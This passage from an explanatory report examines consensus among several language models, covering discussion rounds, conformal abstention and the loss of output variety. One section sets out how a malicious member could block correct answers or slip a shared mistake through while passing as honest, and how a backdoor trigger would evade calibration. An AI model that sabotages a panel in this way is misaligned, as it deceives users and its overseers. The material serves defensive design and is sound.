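In the experiment by Wang, Xie and colleagues, the models then discussed their answers for three more rounds. Discussion made agreement less informative and removed most of the disagreement, which had been a useful warning. Of the 1,963 questions on which the models first disagreed, 469 ended with all three giving the same wrong answer. By the last round, the models were unanimous on 97% of all questions, but nearly 15% of these unanimous answers were wrong.

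The researchers therefore added a conformal method, which uses questions with known answers to decide how much doubt calls for human review:

1. Each model states a probability for every option, and the system averages them across the models.
2. For each calibration question, the system computes a score of 1 minus the average probability of the right option. A high score means that the models did badly.
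3. For a 95% guarantee with 99 calibration questions, the system takes the 95th smallest score as its threshold, $\hat q$.
4. For a new question, it keeps every option with an average probability of at least $1-\hat q$. If one option remains, it answers. If several remain, it passes them to a person, and if none do, it asks for a full review.

If $\hat q$ is 0.90, an option needs a probability of at least 0.10 to stay in the set. The system answers if the top two options average 0.85 and 0.08, because only the first stays in, but it refers the question if they average 0.70 and 0.20. In law, where the models were often confidently wrong, an option needed a probability of only 0.003 to stay in after the last round, and the average set held almost seven of the ten options.

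The set is guaranteed to contain the right option for at least 95% of new questions on average, provided that the new questions are like random draws from the same pool as the calibration questions. This doesn't mean that 95% of the answers the system gives by itself are right. Suppose the system keeps several options for 80 of 100 questions, always including the right one, and keeps a single option for each of the other 20, which is wrong in 5 cases. The set contains the right option for 95 of the 100 questions, but only 15 of the 20 answers that the system gives by itself, or 75%, are right. The guarantee also doesn't cover the hardest questions taken separately, or a system that stops the discussion as soon as a single option remains.

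After the last round, the method flagged 81.9% of the 586 unanimous wrong answers. It also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 unanimous right ones, so it held back about 2.3 right answers for each wrong one. That left roughly 2,400 answers, or 59% of all questions, with nearly 96% accuracy. The discussion and the conformal step together improved rather little on asking the three models once and answering only when they agreed, which would have covered 53% of questions with about 95% accuracy, using 3 model calls per question instead of 12.

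Simply withholding every answer with an average probability below 0.95 also did nearly as well. This cutoff withheld 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the right ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge this, but see an advantage in their method because it provides a guarantee and gives the reviewer a list of plausible options.

The share of questions answered depends on the subject. When the system stopped as soon as it had a single option, it answered 98.2% of mathematics questions but only 6.2% of law questions. Among the law questions it settled before the final round, 90.0% of its answers were right, compared with 67.9% when it stopped at the first unanimous answer. Accuracy did not improve in mathematics.

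### Testing a unanimous answer

ProbeGuard, the medical system described earlier, examines how an agreement came about. Shared errors are an even greater problem for it because its eight samples all come from one model. All eight samples agreed in the first round on 59% of MedQA questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. No voting threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones in these cases, because every vote is unanimous.

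Wang and colleagues use two other signals. They measure whether the conclusions of the eight explanations support one another, assuming that a model with the relevant knowledge will give consistent reasons. They also have the model search for documents that favour other answers, then repeat the question with those documents included. Across three benchmarks, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong majority answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones, so most wrong answers remained.

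The system uses these signals to choose a threshold that limits the error rate among the answers it gives, with a stated level of confidence. This guarantee is closer to what a user wants than one about sets of options, but both depend on future questions resembling the calibration questions. With the limit at 15%, ProbeGuard answered 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions, or about 32% of the whole benchmark, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong.

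The 15% limit is easy to meet, because returning every unanimous answer would have given a 13.4% error rate. Out of 100 unanimous answers, the system withheld about 36 right ones and 8 wrong ones, while withholding the same number at random would have removed 6 wrong ones. With more calibration questions, Wang and colleagues could certify a 10% limit, but the system then answered only 21.9% of the unanimous questions, with a 6.5% error rate.

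### Wrong answers and sabotage

Liu and both teams that studied abstention measured unintentional mistakes. None included a malicious model, so their accuracy figures don't show how well agreement protects against one. A panel can also agree on an answer that is correct but unsafe, such as how to make a poison.

Under unanimity, a malicious member can't get a wrong answer accepted alone, but it can choose which answers to block. If a fifth, malicious model joined Liu's panel on MATH-500 and knew the right answers, it could dissent on the 423 questions where the other four were unanimously right and agree on the 2 where they were unanimously wrong. Users would then receive no right answers, while the share of questions answered wrongly would stay at 0.4%.

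Requiring only three of four members to agree prevents a single member from blocking an answer, but a mistake that two honest members share then needs only one more vote to pass. A malicious member that knows which mistakes models tend to share could wait for a question that produces one and cast that vote, which would look like an ordinary mistake. Conformal calibration wouldn't reveal a member that behaves well until a secret trigger appears, because the calibration questions wouldn't contain the trigger.

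## Does consensus make outputs less varied?

Consensus can reduce variety in three ways. A user who sends the same prompt several times may get fewer distinct responses. An idea that only one member model would have produced may disappear. And people who used to get different answers from different models may all get the same one. How much variety is lost in each way depends on what the members have in common, and in some cases consensus makes responses more varied.

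### Measuring variety

When the probabilities are known, the standard measure is entropy. If a system gives response $y$ the probability $p(y)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H = \sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(y)}$$

A system that always returns the same response has an entropy of 0 bits. Two equally likely responses give 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits. The effective number of responses is the number of equally likely responses that would have the same entropy, and it equals two to the power of the entropy. Two responses with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.47 bits and an effective number of about 1.4.

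Nobody can list every response a language model might give, so researchers usually work from samples. One measure is the share of distinct n-grams, which is the number of different sequences of n words divided by the total number of such sequences. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, which gives 0.67. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow like water" score the maximum of 1, although they express nearly the same idea, because the measure depends more on wording than on ideas.

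In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count meaningfully different responses instead. They treat two responses as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names doesn't count as new. A classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs sorts k responses into groups, and the number of groups is the score, $\text{distinct}_k$. The classifier agreed with human labels on only 71% or 79% of 100 test pairs (the paper gives both figures).

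Varied responses can still be nonsense, so Zhang and colleagues also compute a utility score. A response that repeats an earlier idea scores zero, and one with a new idea scores its quality rating. They weight each response 20% less than the one before it, because fewer users would ask for each additional response. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, gave 6.7 distinct responses out of ten, compared with 2.9 for GPT-4o, but its utility score was lower (2.8 out of 10, compared with 3.3).

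### Entropy can fall or rise

Two small examples show that the minimum rule can raise or lower entropy. Each cell in the first five rows lists the probabilities of the possible responses.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Uniform mixture | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Minimum, before rescaling | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |
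| Minimum | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Entropy of either model | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Entropy of the mixture | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Entropy of the minimum | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the first example, the models share only one response, so the rule removes everything else. In the second, each model usually gives a different response but sometimes gives the other model's usual one. The rule cuts the probability of both responses to 0.1, which makes them equally likely. The result is more varied than either model's output but no more varied than the mixture.

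The gain in the second example also comes with an overlap of only 0.2, so consensus sampling with s = 1 and a single round would leave 80% of requests unanswered. A user who sent ten requests would see 1.3 distinct responses on average, compared with 1.65 from either model and almost 2 from the mixture. The user would therefore see less variety, even though the entropy among the returned answers would be higher.

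Identical members lose nothing, because the minimum of two equal probabilities is the same probability.

The minimum rule can return only responses that the mixture could also return, but it can spread probability more evenly. Suppose model A gives a stock response a probability of 0.84 and sixteen other responses 0.01 each. Model B never gives the stock response and chooses evenly among the other sixteen. The mixture has an entropy of 3.3 bits, or about ten effective responses. The minimum rule drops the stock response and makes the other sixteen equally likely, for an entropy of 4 bits.

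Some of the variety that consensus removes isn't worth keeping. In the earlier example with three models and four responses, consensus sampling at s = 2 has an entropy of 1.59 bits, slightly more than any single model but less than the mixture's 1.92. Nearly all of the difference from the mixture comes from D, the unsafe response. Without D, both systems have an entropy of 1.48 bits.

### Ideas that only one model has

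Consensus discards a response that only one model would give, however good it is. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because that model could be the malicious one. The loss can extend to responses that several models would give. Consensus sampling can return a response only if at least k − s + 1 of the k models give it nonzero probability, since otherwise the s smallest probabilities are all zero. With five models and s = 3, a response that only two models can produce is never returned. Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but the practical effect is similar. If one of three models writes a proof with probability 0.30 and the other two each write it with probability 0.001, a single round at s = 2 returns it about a hundred times less often than the mixture does. Extra rounds would not raise its share of the returned answers.

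The argument for accepting this loss is strongest when nobody can detect the harm by inspecting a response. It is weaker for mathematical proofs, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof from a single model is correct. But the checker can't rule out a message hidden in the proof's wording, so a developer who made an exception for verified proofs would have to accept that risk.

Narrowing can also be useful when a question has a right answer. Chan and colleagues describe a family of combination rules controlled by a single number, τ. When τ is zero or less, the combined system concentrates on responses that all its members could give, and when τ is positive, it spreads over everything that any member could give. In their tests, consensus rules, such as multiplying the members' probabilities, were consistently more accurate than averaging them token by token. But a user who wants ten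 story ideas would probably prefer a positive τ.

### Whose habits survive

When most of the models share a habit, how often it appears in the combined output depends on the rule used to combine them. Suppose three models can answer a question formally or informally, and each style has only one possible wording. Two of the models choose the formal answer 80% of the time, and the third chooses it 20% of the time.

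| Rule | Formal answers | Informal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform mixture | 60% | 40% |
| Minimum | 50% | 50% |
| Consensus sampling, s = 2 | 71% | 29% |
| Quorum of two | 80% | 20% |

The quorum reproduces the preference of the two formal models, regardless of what the third model prefers. The minimum rule gives the third model more influence, because its low probability for the formal answer limits how often the system can return it. However, a minority member can only restrict the other models' answers, so if the two formal models never wrote informally, the minimum rule would never return an informal answer either.

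Members trained on similar text will probably share the style and opinions most common in that text. A quorum would then tend to remove regional expressions, unusual political views and less common ways of explaining an idea, even if one member had learned them well. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) advises developers to expect consensus selection to suppress minority answers wherever the samples really differ. It also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had sharply reduced variety before any selection took place. The paper studied selection among samples from a small model, so it supports the general concern but does not measure the effect of a veto among several models.

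Consensus can reduce variety more across a whole population than for any one user. Suppose four models each return an idea unique to that model 70% of the time and an idea common to all four the other 30%. Someone who uses one model can get two ideas, while people spread across all four can get five between them. If everyone switched to a system that applied the minimum rule to the four models, only the common idea would remain, so each user would lose one idea and the population would lose four.

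Consensus can make outputs more or less repetitive across different prompts. In the prefix test by Narang and colleagues, for example, the minimum rule removed each member's fixed opening word but kept the joke that both members had learned.

### How similar models already are

The variety that consensus can remove also depends on how varied the member models' responses are to begin with. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, most of the large models gave fewer than three distinct responses out of ten. Smaller models in the same family were often more varied. For example, the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters gave 5.7 distinct responses, compared with 3.0 for the one with 27 billion. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the best car to get in 2023, five sample responses all recommended the same Toyota, while eight of the researchers named eight different cars.

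These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact scores may not apply to current models. When three leading models could see their previous answers and had to give a different one, their answers were roughly as varied as those of the human writers. The models could therefore produce alternatives but rarely did so unless asked. Repetition may even be desirable in a car recommendation, and Zhang and colleagues note that consistency matters in healthcare and legal advice.

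Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also measured similarity between models in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They warn that combining models may add little real variety when the models share much of their training.

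Two responses can have a high similarity score and still express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after allowing for this baseline. Nobody knows how this compares with the similarity of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

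Their analysis of metaphors about time shows where consensus could reduce variety most. Of 750 responses from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. The responses also included 36 other comparisons, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Many of the rare ones came from five models that tended to list several metaphors in one response. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.9.

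Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether all the models share the same rare metaphors, which matters most for consensus. If every member sometimes writes about glaciers, the minimum rule can keep that metaphor, but if each member has its own rare metaphors, the rule will leave little besides the common river metaphor.

Mixing models doesn't always add much variety. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) asked models from ten families to interpret psychotherapy cases. It measured variety with the Vendi Score, which uses the similarities between responses to calculate an effective number of distinct ones. The sixteen models together scored 1.69, while repeated samples from one model scored 1.43. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the best single model scored 47.0% for coverage of diverse answers on *NoveltyBench*'s hand-written prompts, and splitting the same number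 of responses between the two most varied models scored 45.6%. Choosing the most varied model for each prompt, with hindsight, reached 59.6%. A test of consensus should therefore include the most varied member alone as well as the mixture.

Similar ideas don't guarantee overlap, though, because the wording must also match. Requiring consensus may therefore remove most of the answers from a group like these sixteen models, even though the group has few distinct ideas to lose.

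### Similar or different members

Kalai and colleagues expect models from different groups or training methods to fail more independently, but the outputs of such models also overlap less. Choosing which models to combine therefore involves a tradeoff between independence and agreement.

The better choice depends on the harm. In an example with invented figures, a developer combines two models at s = 1 and wants to answer at least 90% of requests.

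| | Similar pair | Different pair |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a backdoor in one is also in the other | 30% | 3% |
| Rounds needed | 2 | 22 |
| Ceiling on risk, relative to the safer member | 2 times | 22 times |

The different pair is much safer against hidden 67-bit messages, if the developer has enough compute. The developer might reasonably choose the similar pair against a more common harm such as bad advice, where a factor of 22 matters, as long as a shared backdoor isn't the main worry.

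Choosing between a similar pair of models and a different pair is harder when variety matters. The different pair probably has more ideas, but consensus discards most of those the two models don't share. The similar pair keeps nearly all of its ideas, though they may have had little variety to begin with. A developer who adds an unusual model to make a consensus system more creative may get the opposite result, because that model can block the other models' ideas without being able to get its own accepted.

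*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) recommends choosing members by how differently their outputs behave, because models with different internal representations of a prompt don't necessarily make different errors. It found that models' internal activity was most alike on problems they failed and least alike on problems they solved. If the probabilities of whole responses followed the same pattern, it would be the worst one for consensus, because models would disagree on good answers and agree on bad ones. The pattern may not carry over to those probabilities, but it fits the evidence that models often share errors on questions with known answers.

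### The missing experiment

No study appears to have measured variety under a rule that lets models veto one another's responses. Kalai and colleagues report abstentions and unsafe outputs, while Narang and colleagues mainly count useful and unwanted behaviour. The closest result is the nearly even split between "Joke:" and "Humor:" after semantic smoothing, but it covers only the choice between two labels.

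A suitable experiment could use the 100 hand-written prompts from *NoveltyBench* and two groups of models, one fine-tuned from the same base model and the other trained independently. For each prompt, the researchers would collect responses from every member, the uniform mixture, the token-level rules and whole-output consensus, all at the same temperature. They would count distinct responses per ten requests and per ten returned answers, so that abstentions couldn't make a system look more varied than users would find it. The utility score would show whether the extra responses were any good.

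Ten responses would be too few to tell which unique ideas disappear. An idea with a 5% chance of appearing in each response is missing from ten samples about 60% of the time, but from a hundred only 0.6% of the time. With a hundred samples from each member, the researchers could identify ideas that apparently only one member produced, then check how many still appeared under each rule. They could measure the loss across users by comparing a simulated population spread evenly over the members with one that all used the consensus system. Human answers collected under supervision would show how much variety people produce on the same prompts.

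The experiment should also test whether a different prompt can restore some of the variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. The share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. With consensus, such a prompt could send each member towards a different unusual idea. The members would then overlap less, and the system might abstain more often or fall back on the few ideas they still share.
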